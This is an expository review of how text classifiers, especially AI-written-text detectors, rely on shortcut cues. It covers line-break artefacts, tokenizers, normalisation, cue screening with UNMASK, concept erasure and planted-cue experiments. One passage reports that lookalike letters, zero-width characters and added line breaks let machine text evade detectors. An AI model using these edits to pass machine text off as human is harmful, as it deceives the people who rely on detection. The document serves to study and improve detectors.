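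The effect is also one-sided. Imposing the machine profile on correctly labelled human texts flips at most 2% of any detector's decisions. Voznyuk and Grabovoy conclude that all three detectors treat wrapped text as evidence of human authorship but that none treats unwrapped text as evidence of a machine. For RADAR, a mean shift of zero is hard to reconcile with the first claim. The second claim rests on flip rates, and a score that starts far on the human side can move a long way without crossing the threshold. In practice, though, this shortcut mainly causes detectors to miss machine texts, and adding line breaks could make the HC3 detector considerably easier to evade.

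### What the tokenizer removes

A model cannot use a formatting cue that its tokenizer removes. The tokenizer splits text into short pieces before the model processes it, and tokenizers treat white space differently. RoBERTa's tokenizer keeps line breaks and repeated spaces. DeBERTa-v3's tokenizer, which uses the SentencePiece method, merges repeated spaces and drops line breaks. The original and stripped versions of an abstract therefore become identical input, and changing the line breaks cannot affect DeBERTa's output.

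Voznyuk and Grabovoy fine-tuned both models on each of the ten sets. For models trained and tested on texts from the same arXiv set, the macro-F1 scores differ widely.

| arXiv set | Surface-feature classifier | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.687 |
| SemEval 2024 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.711 |
| COLING 2025 | 0.951 | 0.995 | 0.773 |

The surface-feature classifier beat DeBERTa on these sets, but RoBERTa matched it on two and was well ahead on the third, so the claim in the paper's abstract that the classifier beat every detector is incorrect. A developer who switched from DeBERTa to RoBERTa on these benchmarks would see a gain of more than 0.2 and might credit the better model, when much of the gain came from a tokenizer that preserves the artefact.

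It is less certain how much of the difference is due to the tokenizer. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual model that also uses SentencePiece, and it labelled every arXiv text in their comparison correctly. Their task was probably easier, because their machine abstracts all came from ChatGPT, whereas the M4 set in the table above mixes five generators. Still, a model with this type of tokenizer can do very well on arXiv abstracts, and Voznyuk and Grabovoy accept that a larger or better-tuned model might have scored higher than their DeBERTa. The cleaner comparison keeps the model fixed and changes the data. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy stripped the formatting from the training and test texts, RoBERTa's scores on the arXiv sets fell by 0.225 on average, to about 0.77, which is close to DeBERTa's best.

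### Training on normalised text

Normalisation strips the formatting from every text before training, which prevents the detector from learning the cue. To see whether this helps, Voznyuk and Grabovoy tested each fine-tuned model on the nine sets it was not trained on, after removing test texts that nearly duplicated its training texts. The generalisation gap is a model's score on its own set minus its mean score on the other nine.

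| Model and training text | Own set | Other sets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, original | 0.981 | 0.662 | 0.320 |
| RoBERTa, normalised | 0.907 | 0.692 | 0.216 |
| DeBERTa, original | 0.878 | 0.649 | 0.229 |
| DeBERTa, normalised | 0.878 | 0.651 | 0.227 |

RoBERTa's gap shrinks by 0.104, or about a third, but over 70% of that comes from a loss of 0.074 on the model's own set rather than from better generalisation. The rest is a gain of 0.030 elsewhere. The lower score on its own set is a fairer measure, since part of the old score came from the artefact, but a smaller gap alone does not mean that a detector works better on new texts. DeBERTa serves as a control because its tokenizer was already discarding the line breaks, and normalisation makes almost no difference to it.

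Normalisation helps much more where the artefact had done the most harm. The RoBERTa models trained on the original arXiv abstracts scored 0.333 on all four sets from outside the M4 family because they gave every text the same label. A detector that counts line breaks would do this when neither class has the line-break pattern it learned. After normalisation, the mean score rose to 0.652. The model trained on the COLING set gained 0.411, reaching about 0.74, but the one trained on the M4 set gained only 0.197, reaching about 0.53. Random guessing would score 0.5, so the M4 model stopped making the line-break error but learned little about machine authorship that applies to other sets.

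Voznyuk and Grabovoy also tried to keep the original texts and reduce the weight of the examples that the artefact gives away. The surface-feature classifier assigns each training text's correct label a probability p, and the text then gets the weight

w = 1 − p,

which they rescale so that the weights average 1 and cap at ten times that average. On the arXiv sets, p is about 0.99 for almost every text. Training then depends on a handful of exceptions, and on the SemEval set both models ended up giving every text the same label. The method did help slightly on sets with weaker artefacts. On IDMGSP, for instance, it raised the score on other sets from 0.669 to 0.684.

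Normalisation also has drawbacks. A developer who trains on normalised text must normalise incoming texts in the same way, and some kinds of normalisation alter more than layout. *NormDetect* (2026) tests two edits that readers cannot see. Swapping letters for lookalikes from other alphabets cut the share of machine texts detected from 75.5% to 4.2%, and inserting zero-width characters cut it to 2.0%. Undoing these edits before scoring brought the share back to 56.3% and 62.0% respectively. However, a fixed replacement table also rewrites characters in web addresses, code and names in human texts. Kirichenko reports that removing emphasis markers left the full text identical character for character but changed which parts the software counted as headings. This turned a confident "machine" verdict into "human" for every model the test applied to.

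The surface-feature classifier is only a partial guide to which datasets need this treatment. Across the ten sets, its macro-F1 predicts how strongly the HC3 detector relies on formatting (rank correlation of 0.94 with ARS_net), but not how badly a detector trained on one set will do on the others (−0.16, consistent with no relation). Six of the ten sets belong to the M4 family, so there are fewer than ten independent cases. Still, it makes sense that macro-F1 doesn't predict performance on other sets, because a detector trained on a set with a strong artefact may also learn other cues that carry over, and a set without one may cover only a narrow kind of text.

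### What is left once the formatting is gone

After normalisation, the surface-feature classifier still scores 0.73 to 0.75 on the arXiv sets, so the line breaks were the strongest artefact there but not the only difference between the classes. On GPABench2 and CHEAT, the four formatting features barely separate the classes (AUC 0.52 to 0.55), but all 27 features together reach at least 0.833. Surface features also separate the classes on other benchmarks. *SV-Detect* (2026) trained a logistic regression on hand-written patterns, including typographic marks, stock phrases and leftovers from prompts, and got an AUC of 0.76 to 0.82 on one benchmark and 0.88 to 0.91 on another.

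The available edits change only white space and punctuation style, so differences in word length are among those that remain. No edit that keeps the words can remove these differences. A detector could therefore show no shift on CHEAT and still depend heavily on word length.

A tester could replace words with longer or shorter synonyms and use synonyms of equal length as the placebo, but replacing words also changes other things that detectors measure. RAID's synonym attack, which replaces up to half of the words, lowered the accuracy of Binoculars, a detector based on how predictable a text is to language models, by 36 points. The same attack raised the accuracy of the larger GPT-2 detector by 23 points. RAID attributes the rise to the use of BERT to choose the synonyms, which made the texts more like the GPT-2 output that the detector was trained on. An edit meant to test word length could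 therefore produce a large shift even in a detector that does not use word length. The equal-length placebo would remove this effect only if its replacements were as predictable and natural as the others, which a tester would have to measure separately.

### When style is evidence of authorship

A detector may be right to use word length. Style depends directly on who or what wrote a text, whereas in natural language inference the word "pool" has no bearing on whether one sentence contradicts another. A stylistic difference is legitimate evidence if it would persist when people and models wrote the same kind of text for the same purpose and the same software processed all the texts. The line breaks in the arXiv abstracts clearly fail this test, but a model's preference for long abstract nouns might pass it.

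In most datasets, the purpose and the software differ along with the author, so the data can't show which of these a detector responds to. The HC3 study reported that ChatGPT writes formally while people use slang and abbreviations such as "LOL", but many of the human answers came from Reddit, where people write less formally than they would in a report. Kirichenko had the same model do the same task under differently worded instructions, ranging from a neutral specification to a request to avoid typical marks of machine text. The average score fell under three of the four scoring methods and rose under the fourth, in which a language model acted as judge. Because a machine wrote all the texts, none of these changes reflected a difference in authorship.

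Many readers take the em dash as a sign of machine writing, but how often a generator uses it can depend heavily on the prompt. In CrisisFake, 21.3% of the posts generated with an emotional framing contain one, compared with about 1% of the human posts. Only 0.3% of the posts generated without that framing contain one, so when those are compared with the human posts, an em dash is weak evidence that a person wrote the post. A detector trained on the emotional posts would learn a real pattern in the generator's output, but one that appears only under certain instructions.

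A stylistic cue can reverse even when it is unrelated to prompts or file formats. In *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Fast-DetectGPT, which relies on machine text being more predictable to a language model than human text. Its AUC was 0.99 on ChatGPT's texts in M4. They then tested it on passages by seven well-known authors, including Jane Austen and Mark Twain, and on imitations by small models that they had trained further on each author's work. For one of these models, the AUC was 0.09, meaning that the detector nearly always ranked a real passage as more machine-like than an imitation. Much machine text really is more predictable, and this is not an artifact of data collection, but relying on predictability here produced the wrong ranking.

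Whether a stylistic cue is legitimate depends partly on where the detector will be used. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) found that the features behind detectors' predictions differ markedly between two large benchmarks, which is evidence against a single stable mark of machine authorship. *Exploring the Limitations of Detecting Machine-Generated Text* (2024) found that detectors make more mistakes on easy-to-read texts than on complex ones. A school using a detector that relies on such a cue would need to know how reliable the cue is for its own pupils' writing, including that of pupils who write simply. A format counterfactual can't show this. The school would need texts by those pupils and by current models, written to the same assignments and submitted through the same form.

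## Screening many candidate cues: which ones does the model use?

The tests of line breaks and edited premises all began with a cue somebody already suspected. A developer with a new dataset may not suspect any cue, or may have a list of several hundred patterns without knowing which matter. Ravuru and Srivastava built UNMASK for this situation. A language model proposes candidate cues, statistical tests discard those that do not predict a label, and edits then show which of the remaining cues a trained classifier uses.

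Their classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, were trained on human-written text: MultiNLI, the CivilComments collection of online comments (labelled toxic or not), and two sets of film reviews. The method does not depend on who wrote the text, so it should also work on synthetic data, but they did not demonstrate this. The closest they came was a search for patterns in RewardBench2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected chatbot responses, but they had no model to test. In its maths questions, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had an odds ratio of 22.7 for the preferred response.

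### From 5,000 texts to ten rules

GPT-4o reads 5,000 MultiNLI training pairs in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns that recur. For each pattern, it writes a one-line Python rule that returns true or false for any pair. One rule, for example, returns true if the premise and hypothesis share more than two words. Each rule can be run on the whole dataset to find the pattern, and later on edited pairs to confirm that the edit removed it. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks each rule against the examples that prompted it, and GPT-4o rewrites the faulty ones. Dropping the rules that still failed and merging near-duplicates reduced 625 proposals to 172.

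The next step is to find out which rules predict a label. For each rule and label, Ravuru and Srivastava count how many pairs match the rule and how many have the label, and apply Fisher's exact test. This gives the probability of an association at least as strong as the observed one if the rule and the label were unrelated. With 172 rules and three labels there are 516 tests, so a 5% threshold would let through about 26 associations by luck alone. They therefore control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false associations among the accepted ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by sorting the m p-values from smallest to largest and accepting the first k, where k is the largest number for which

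p(k) ≤ (k / m) × 0.05.

An accepted association must then hold in the held-out 30% of the sample, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 in both parts. Two more filters drop rules that match over 90% of the examples with a label, and rules whose matches have that label less than 35% of the time. A score that combines the odds ratio with these two percentages determines the final ten rules.

The cut-offs affect the result. The rule for more than two shared words later produced the largest shift, but it barely passed both filters. It matches 88.5% of entailments, and only 39% of its matches are entailments. The choice of language model seems to matter less. When Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the search with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, it proposed nine of the same ten patterns.

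A more serious restriction is that every cue must be expressible as a short rule. The method cannot find shortcuts based on topic or style, as the paper acknowledges. This would matter more for synthetic text, where the generator's tone may differ between labels in ways a word list cannot capture.

### Editing each cue out

Before making any edits, Ravuru and Srivastava tested the classifiers on pairs where a cue is misleading. For a cue associated with contradiction, they measured how often each classifier wrongly labeled pairs with that cue as contradictions. All ten cues were associated with a higher rate of such errors in both classifiers. This is only a correlation, because pairs with a negation, for example, may resemble contradictions in other ways.

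GPT-4o then edits the cue out of each pair, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without seeing the intended label. An edit fails if the rule still matches or if Qwen3-32B's label differs from the intended one. When an edit fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again. The whole process cost about $10 for MultiNLI.

For each accepted edit, d is the fall in the classifier's probability for the label associated with the cue. A paired t-test compares the mean fall over n pairs with its standard error:

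t = mean(d) / (SD(d) / √n).

A cue counts as used if the mean fall is over 3 percentage points and the p-value is below 0.01. The shifts below appear to be BERT's, since RoBERTa's were under 3 points for three of these cues.

| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Pairs | Score shift (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | 106 | 15.0 | both |
| Shared words are over 50% of the shorter sentence | entailment | 3.18 | 188 | 13.2 | both |
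| Shared words are over 40% of all distinct words | entailment | 3.08 | 141 | 11.4 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | 93 | 11.1 | both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | 8.6 | both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | 7.9 | both |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative ones in only one | contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | 10.1 | BERT |
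| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | 6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | 6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | 7.4 | neither |

The edits confirmed that BERT uses nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa uses six, with the same verdicts in three training runs. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Ravuru and Srivastava scored every run on the same edited pairs, so any flaw in those pairs would affect every run. A cue's odds ratio was a poor guide to the size of the shift. The rank correlation between the two was −0.30 across the ten cues, which is consistent with no relation for so few cues.

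The nine cues also overlap. Of the ten candidates, three concern shared words, six concern negative or absolute words, and one concerns length. So many premises contain "there", "is", "was" or "are" that the rule requiring one of them mostly detects "no" or "none" in the hypothesis, which the general negation rule also detects. It is fairer to say that the method found three kinds of cue (shared words, negation and length) and that BERT uses all three.

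Ravuru and Srivastava describe RoBERTa as immune to three cues that BERT uses. The evidence is good for one, the cue involving "no" or "none" in the hypothesis, where RoBERTa's score barely moved (t = −0.11; a negative t means the score fell). For the other two, t was −1.67 and −1.38, which could easily reflect a small real effect. A significant result for BERT and a non-significant one for RoBERTa do not establish that the models differ. Since both models scored the same pairs, a tester could subtract RoBERTa's fall from BERT's on each pair and test the difference.

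### The highest odds ratio rests on about six examples

Ravuru and Srivastava list the cue with an odds ratio of 10.01 as exploited by neither model. This result is not strong enough to support their claim that the cue is an example of an artefact that is present but unused.

The odds ratio comes from the held-out part of the sample, about 1,500 pairs. The rule matched 1.0% of the contradictions there, and 83% of its matches were contradictions. These figures are consistent with six matches, five of them contradictions. With counts this small, a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.2 to over 80.

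The edit test was also small, with 27 pairs. The mean fall was 7.4 points, larger than the fall for two of the cues that the same test confirmed for BERT. It missed the threshold because the estimate was imprecise (t = −1.64, p = 0.11). These numbers imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly a 2-point rise to a 17-point fall, which includes both no effect and an effect larger than any in the table.

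Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real effect. Ravuru and Srivastava put the power of this test at 0.34. They concede that this is low but argue that the small effect is consistent with the model not using the cue. Their figure corresponds to a 5% threshold, and at the 1% threshold they set for confirming a cue, the power is only about 0.15. They would have needed about 120 pairs to reach the customary 0.8 for an effect of this size. The cue is therefore unconfirmed, but there isn't enough evidence to call it unused, particularly as it had passed the earlier check on misleading examples.

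Significant results from underpowered experiments also tend to exaggerate the true effect, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains. The paper presents evidence that such experiments are widespread in language research. With 27 pairs this noisy, only a mean fall of about 12.5 points or more would have passed the 1% threshold, so if the true fall were 7 points, the test could have confirmed the cue only by overestimating it. The 10.1-point shift for the cue with 47 pairs may also be exaggerated, though to a lesser degree, so it is less reliable than the 7.9-point shift from 421 pairs.

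### What else the edits changed

In the audit of 100 accepted edits, the reviewer judged that 94 had kept the correct label, including 49 of the 50 edits to online comments and 45 of the 50 edits to inference pairs. The 10% error rate for inference pairs could account for much of a shift of 7 to 15 points. Suppose that one edit in ten turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, and that the classifier correctly lowered its probability of contradiction by 0.7 on those pairs. The mean probability would fall by 7 points even if the classifier used no shortcut.

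This is probably too pessimistic. Ravuru and Srivastava call the five failures borderline, such as a change from "never" to "rarely", and a more lenient reviewer would have accepted all 50. RoBERTa's results also suggest that not many of the edits that removed "no" and "none" changed the correct label. If many had, RoBERTa, the more accurate model, should have responded to them too.

There was no placebo edit, so the shifts include any effect of rewriting itself. The originals came from the training data, and a classifier may be more confident about a text it has trained on than about a reworded version. This effect cannot be large for every kind of edit, since some edits produced almost no shift. But it may account for part of the shifts for the overlap cues, which were the largest, because reducing the overlap between two sentences to two words takes much more rewriting than removing one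 "no".

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) showed how unrequested changes can mislead a test. The study examined reward models, which score a chatbot's responses. The researchers added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to begin with a consonant. Although instructed to change nothing else, GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite, which makes it look as though the reward model gives lower scores to reviews that open with a vowel.

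Their remedy is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o removes the cue from a text and then puts it back, and the tester compares these two versions instead of using the original:

effect = mean of [s(cue removed, then restored) − s(cue removed)].

GPT-4o has rewritten both versions, so neither has typos. The review above scored −5.6 again once it began with a vowel, so the estimated effect of the vowel was zero. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as Reber and colleagues added typos, while the two-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. The two-rewrite method is unbiased if the unrequested changes are the same in both directions and affect the score independently of the cue. Applying it to the MultiNLI edits would take one more rewrite per pair, but restoring an overlap of several words might introduce different unrequested changes from removing it.

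### Cues that disappear together

One MultiNLI pair has the hypothesis that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o deleted "all" twice from the premise and reworded the hypothesis so that the temples "cannot" use the form because the style is "unknown". This single edit stopped four of the ten rules from matching.

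By default, GPT-4o removes every confirmed pattern that it finds in a text, and the method credits the whole shift to each of them. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat the shift as an upper bound on each cue's contribution. To see when this holds, let s(a, b) be the mean score with cue A present or absent and cue B present or absent. The shift from removing both is

s(1, 1) − s(0, 0) = [s(1, 1) − s(0, 1)] + [s(0, 1) − s(0, 0)].

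The first bracket is the shift from removing A alone, and the second is B's effect on texts without A. The joint shift is at least as large as A's own unless B lowers the score, in which case the two effects partly cancel and the joint shift is too small to be an upper bound on A's shift.

The bound can also fail when a rule defines its cue too narrowly. The negation rule lists "not" and "can't" but omits "cannot", so the edited sentence about temples passes the check even though it still contains a negation. A classifier that responds to negation in general might hardly react to this edit, so the measured shift would understate its reliance on negation.

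For CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava also ran a stricter test with single-target edits, in which GPT-4o removes one cue and keeps the others. With joint edits, all ten cues passed for both models, and BERT's probability of "toxic" fell by 24 to 67 points. With single-target edits, every cue except interjections and exclamations (p = 0.068) passed for BERT. The 24-point drop for that cue under joint edits probably came largely from the insults or group names that the same edits removed.

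A model may also use a cue that fails the single-target test, because another cue can keep the score high, as with "swimming" and "pool". Single-target edits can therefore understate a cue's role, while joint edits can overstate it, so it is more informative to report both.

The largest shift in CivilComments, 67 points, came from removing words such as "idiot" and "stupid". An insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic, so this cue belongs at least partly to the core feature. Mentions of religion, race and sexual orientation are more convincing shortcuts, with shifts of 43 to 52 points. The language model's proposals were also most useful for these cues. A simpler search that ranked single words by their association with the label returned only insults, while UNMASK's rules covered six of the eight identity groups that the dataset's developers had labelled by hand.

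### Sentiment words: cues that seemed to have no effect

The film reviews gave the opposite result. The search found ten cues in each of the two datasets, IMDB and SST-2, and nearly all were words such as "terrible" and "superb". Thirteen of the twenty occurred often enough to test on BERT, and the edits confirmed none of them. The average shift was 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDB.

Ravuru and Srivastava offer two explanations that are hard to reconcile, that the model has learned to ignore these words and that sentiment words predict the label because they express what the task measures. The second is more plausible, since a sentiment classifier that ignored "terrible" would be strange. An editor who removes "terrible" but keeps the review negative has to leave or add other negative wording, which the classifier can use instead. The test therefore shows that these particular words add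 little beyond the sentiment they express, but not that BERT ignores them.

Measuring changes in probability may also understate the model's reliance on some cues. An IMDB review averages 231 tokens and usually contains several expressions of opinion, so the probability can stay close to 1 after the edit. In that range, a large fall in log-odds may lower the probability by less than 3 percentage points. The experiment also used only one training run of one model.

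### The best repair differed between tasks

The confirmed cues can also help repair the classifier, because the rules divide the training data into groups by label and by whether the cue is present. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, falls when the classifier makes errors on texts whose cue points to the wrong label. Ravuru and Srivastava compared several ways of raising it. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on groups of equal size. Product of experts adds a small model that takes only the cues as input, which reduces the main model's training benefit from learning them. LEACE erases the cues' directions from the activations.

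| Method (BERT) | MultiNLI, worst group | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| DFR | 37.9% | 71.8% |
| Product of experts | 71.3% | 66.0% |
| Product of experts, weighted by group | 73.2% | 64.7% |
| LEACE | 35.2% | 65.4% |

DFR was the best method on CivilComments but made results much worse on MultiNLI. The MultiNLI figures are somewhat noisy because the worst group has only 87 pairs, but the ranking is similar on HANS, a test set of sentence pairs with misleading word overlap. On HANS, the weighted product of experts raised BERT's accuracy from 52% to 65%, while DFR did no better than ordinary training. The proposed explanation, which Ravuru and Srivastava did not test, is that identity terms mostly point towards one class, which retraining the last layer can correct, whereas the MultiNLI cues point towards all three labels.

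They also repeated the edits on some of the repaired MultiNLI classifiers. DFR reduced the average shift by 62% and product of experts by 52%, but DFR's worst-group accuracy was far lower. A smaller shift therefore doesn't prove that a classifier is better, because a damaged classifier that is less sure of everything would also shift less.

The gain from testing cues individually was small. On CivilComments, DFR with the nine cues that passed the single-target test scored 71.8%, compared with 70.7% with all ten. The standard deviations over three training runs were 1.9 and 2.8 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

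### Why LEACE was costly

LEACE lowered BERT's accuracy by about 15 points on MultiNLI and from 80% to 63% on SNLI. On IMDB, where the edits had confirmed no cues, erasing eight sentiment cues reduced accuracy from 92% to 72%. RoBERTa lost only about two points on SNLI, so the loss in accuracy depends on the model as well as the cue.

LEACE applies a linear map P to each activation vector x so that no linear classifier can predict the cue z from the result. This holds exactly when P Cov(x, z) = 0. Among the maps that meet this condition, LEACE uses the one that changes the activations least on average. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) point out in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that the procedure does not use the label y. If the cue and the label are strongly correlated, their directions in the activations tend to lie close together, and erasing the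 cue's direction removes part of the label's.

The cue direction v and the task direction u have unit length, and ρ is the cosine of the angle between them. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that removing v by orthogonal projection shortens u to √(1 − ρ²), so u keeps 80% of its length when ρ = 0.6 and only 44% when ρ = 0.9. If u and v are not parallel, a different linear map can remove v and preserve u exactly, but it must amplify some other direction by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is about 2.3 when ρ = 0.9. These lengths don't translate directly into accuracy, but they explain why overlapping directions are hard to separate.

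Holstege and colleagues developed such a map by adding the condition P Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y). They tested it with BERT on short biographies, where the task was to recognise professors and the cue to remove was gender. As they strengthened the correlation between gender and being a professor, their method increasingly outperformed LEACE in overall and worst-group accuracy. However, they also proved that both maps lead to the same predictions if a developer then retrains the last layer without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). The predictions then depend only on which directions the map removes, and both maps remove the same ones.

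A loss of accuracy after erasure is weak evidence that a model was using a shortcut. In MultiNLI, for example, negation is more common in contradictions, and erasing it probably removed legitimate evidence along with the artefact.

### A test by retraining on synthetic answers

Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, tested a cue in synthetic data by changing the training set instead of editing a trained model's inputs. The dataset, GooseReason-0.7M, contains 700,000 multiple-choice questions on maths, code and science. For each question, its developers hid a passage of a real document and had a language model write plausible but wrong replacements. Only the correct answer is original text, so a model could learn to recognise original text instead of working out the answer.

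Each model in the experiment was a policy, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to read a question and write the letter of an answer, with a reward for each correct letter. A policy can rely on a cue just as a conventional classifier can, but it chooses among the answers it is shown and does not give each text a score that a tester could compare before and after an edit.

Xin first trained a classifier to separate the original answers from the generated ones using five surface statistics, such as the share of rare words and the variation in sentence length. Its AUC was 0.562 over 315,499 answers, so the artefact is detectable but weak. The AUC was slightly higher in maths (0.584) and science (0.583), but 0.416 in code. In the ten code questions Xin checked, every wrong answer was the correct code with one small change, such as "<" turned into ">".

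That explains why the classifier had little to learn from code, but classes that look identical should give an AUC of 0.5. With over 100,000 code answers, 0.416 is too far below that to be chance. One possible cause is how Xin split the data. If some answers to a question were in the training set and others in the test set, a flexible classifier could memorise that a piece of code was wrong and mark its near-identical correct version as wrong too. A logistic regression, which is less able to memorise, scored 0.503.

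To test whether a policy would use the artefact, Xin trained two copies of Qwen3-1.7B, one on the original data and one on a control set. In the control set, another language model had paraphrased every answer, right and wrong, so that all of them were generated text. For code, that model only renamed variables and changed formatting and comments, because a full paraphrase might have repaired the deliberate error. Both policies had the same number of training questions available.

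The test used 900 new questions in three versions: the original, a neutral version with all answers paraphrased, and an adversarial version in which one wrong answer had its original wording back. The exploitation gap is

gap = accuracy on neutral version − accuracy on adversarial version.

| Policy trained on | Original | Neutral | Adversarial | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.283 | 0.212 | 0.191 | 0.021 |
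| Paraphrased data | 0.299 | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.027 |

Xin expected that if the first policy had learned to use the artefact, its gap would be larger than the control's. Its gap was slightly smaller, and Xin concludes that the policy did not exploit the artefact under this amount of training, even though the artefact was detectable.

### What this null result can rule out

The adversarial version may not detect a policy that relies on whether an answer sounds human or generated. In the original data, the correct answer has human wording, while a language model wrote the wrong ones. Xin restored the original wording of a wrong answer, which the language model had written. A policy that had learned to prefer human text would have no reason to choose that answer, and one that had learned to avoid the generator's style would do better on this version, making the gap smaller. A clearer test would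 include a wrong answer taken from a real document.

The measurement is too imprecise to settle the question, even if the direction of the prediction is right. An accuracy near 0.2 on 900 questions has a standard error of about 0.013. If the neutral and adversarial versions are treated as independent samples, the standard error is about 0.02 for each gap and about 0.027 for the difference between the two gaps. The observed difference is −0.006, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.06 to 0.05. The data are compatible with a gap that is 5 points larger for the policy trained on the original data, which would be substantial at this level of accuracy. The true standard errors may be smaller because the versions share the same questions, but calculating them would require the individual answers.

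The policies also learned little that a shortcut could distort. Random guessing among four answers gives 25% accuracy, and the policies scored a little above that on the original questions and below it on the other two versions. In maths, the policy trained on the original data got only 10% of the neutral questions right, which is far too low to be explained by random guessing. The cause could be a strong preference for certain letters, replies without a valid letter, or paraphrases that spoiled the correct answer. Whatever the cause, such a policy is poorly suited to testing how models choose answers.

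Training also lasted only 60 steps, with eight answers or questions per step, so each policy saw at most 480 of its 3,000 training questions. Xin accepts that longer training might produce a shortcut and that a single run per policy gives no estimate of how much results vary between runs.

The results by subject add little. According to the paper's text, the control policy's gap was at least as large as the gap for the original data in both code and science, but the reported science gaps are 0.050 for the control and 0.063 for the original data. With 300 questions per subject, the samples are too small to tell us much about either ordering. In maths both gaps were negative (−0.033 for the original data and −0.027 for the control), which Xin attributes to the subject rather than to noise because it appeared in both policies. But both policies answered the same 300 questions, so an unusual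 sample would have affected both in the same way.

With 900 questions, the experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the gaps only if that difference was about 0.08 or more. By the same rough calculation, detecting a difference of 0.03 would take nearly 6,000 questions. It would also require several training runs of a policy that can answer them well above chance.

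## Planted cues: which of two does a classifier follow?

A researcher who searches a real dataset for shortcuts may overlook a cue or misjudge whether the model uses it. Planting a cue removes the first risk, because the researcher knows which texts contain the cue, how closely it correlates with the label, and what answers a classifier would give if it followed the cue. Zhou and colleagues, for example, added the word "honestly" to reviews. A test that misses a planted shortcut is too weak. Planting also allows a fair comparison between cues, since the researcher can make them predict the label equally well.

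### Two cues that always occur together

In an August 2026 experiment, researchers trained classifiers to tell Spanish code from English prose. A passage counted as code if it contained at least one line of source code, so the text around that line could be in either language. The researchers kept the other two cells of this 2 × 2 grid, English code and Spanish prose, for testing.

| | Code | Prose |
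|---|---|---|
| Spanish | training, label X | test only |
| English | test only | training, label Y |

Language and code both predict the label perfectly in training, so the data give no reason to prefer either. Which one is the core feature depends only on what the developer wanted the label to mean. The two cues predict different labels only in the test cells. A classifier that follows language labels Spanish prose X and English code Y, while one that follows code does the reverse. Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, followed language when the researchers fine-tuned it on these passages.

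They repeated this with 37 cues, including capital letters, hedging, passive voice, a single planted word ("walnut"), harmful advice and lying. Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 could fill all four cells. They ran each of these both ways round (English code against Spanish prose, for example), which gives 1,326 contests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, using the same list of topics for both classes, and a program added mechanical marks such as capitals. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the validator, labelled each cue in each passage separately.

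### From log-odds to feature strength

Let L be the classifier's mean log-odds for X over Y in a cell. The measure of which cue wins is

D(language, code) = ½ [L(Spanish prose) − L(English code)].

D is positive if the classifier follows language and negative if it follows code. For example, a hypothetical classifier with L = 7 on Spanish prose and L = −3 on English code has D = 5. The subtraction removes any general preference for one letter, so adding 2 to every score would change the two values to 9 and −1 but leave D at 5.

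The researchers then gave each cue a single number S, its feature strength, such that

D(A, B) ≈ S(A) − S(B).

This works like Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game. Only the differences between strengths matter, so adding the same constant to every strength doesn't change the predictions. The strengths come from a least-squares fit, which minimizes the total squared error of these predictions.

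To test the idea, the researchers left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the rest, and predicted the missing result. They predicted the winner correctly for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuned models and 96.5% with activation probes. Their predictions of the size of D were less accurate, with a fit of 0.74 for fine-tuning and 0.85 for probes, where 1 is perfect. This is still a good result, since 37 numbers summarise 663 pairs. Spanish and "leetspeak" (for example, writing 4 for a and 3 for e) were among the strongest cues. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest.

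A D near zero could mean that the classifier relies equally on both cues or that it uses neither. In about 40% of the fine-tuning runs on closely matched cues, the model gave the same label to nearly every passage, which also puts D near zero. When D is large, the losing cue may still add to the score.

AI agents ran most of the experiments, nobody reviewed the code in detail, and the generated passages were only spot-checked. The researchers put the chance that their overall account is correct at about 80% and thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong.

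### Length as a possible third cue

The researchers matched passage lengths in the test cells but not in the training cells. If the Spanish code passages were usually shorter than the English prose ones, a classifier could also have learned that short passages get the label X.

Length could not then have directly decided a contest. A classifier that favours X for short passages will do so about equally in both test cells, and the subtraction in D removes the effect. For the same reason, the test can't show whether the classifier uses length. A classifier that had learned only length would have a D near zero, which would count as a tie between language and code. That classifier would also give most of the matched passages the same label, so on the test cells alone it would look like a model that had learned nothing.

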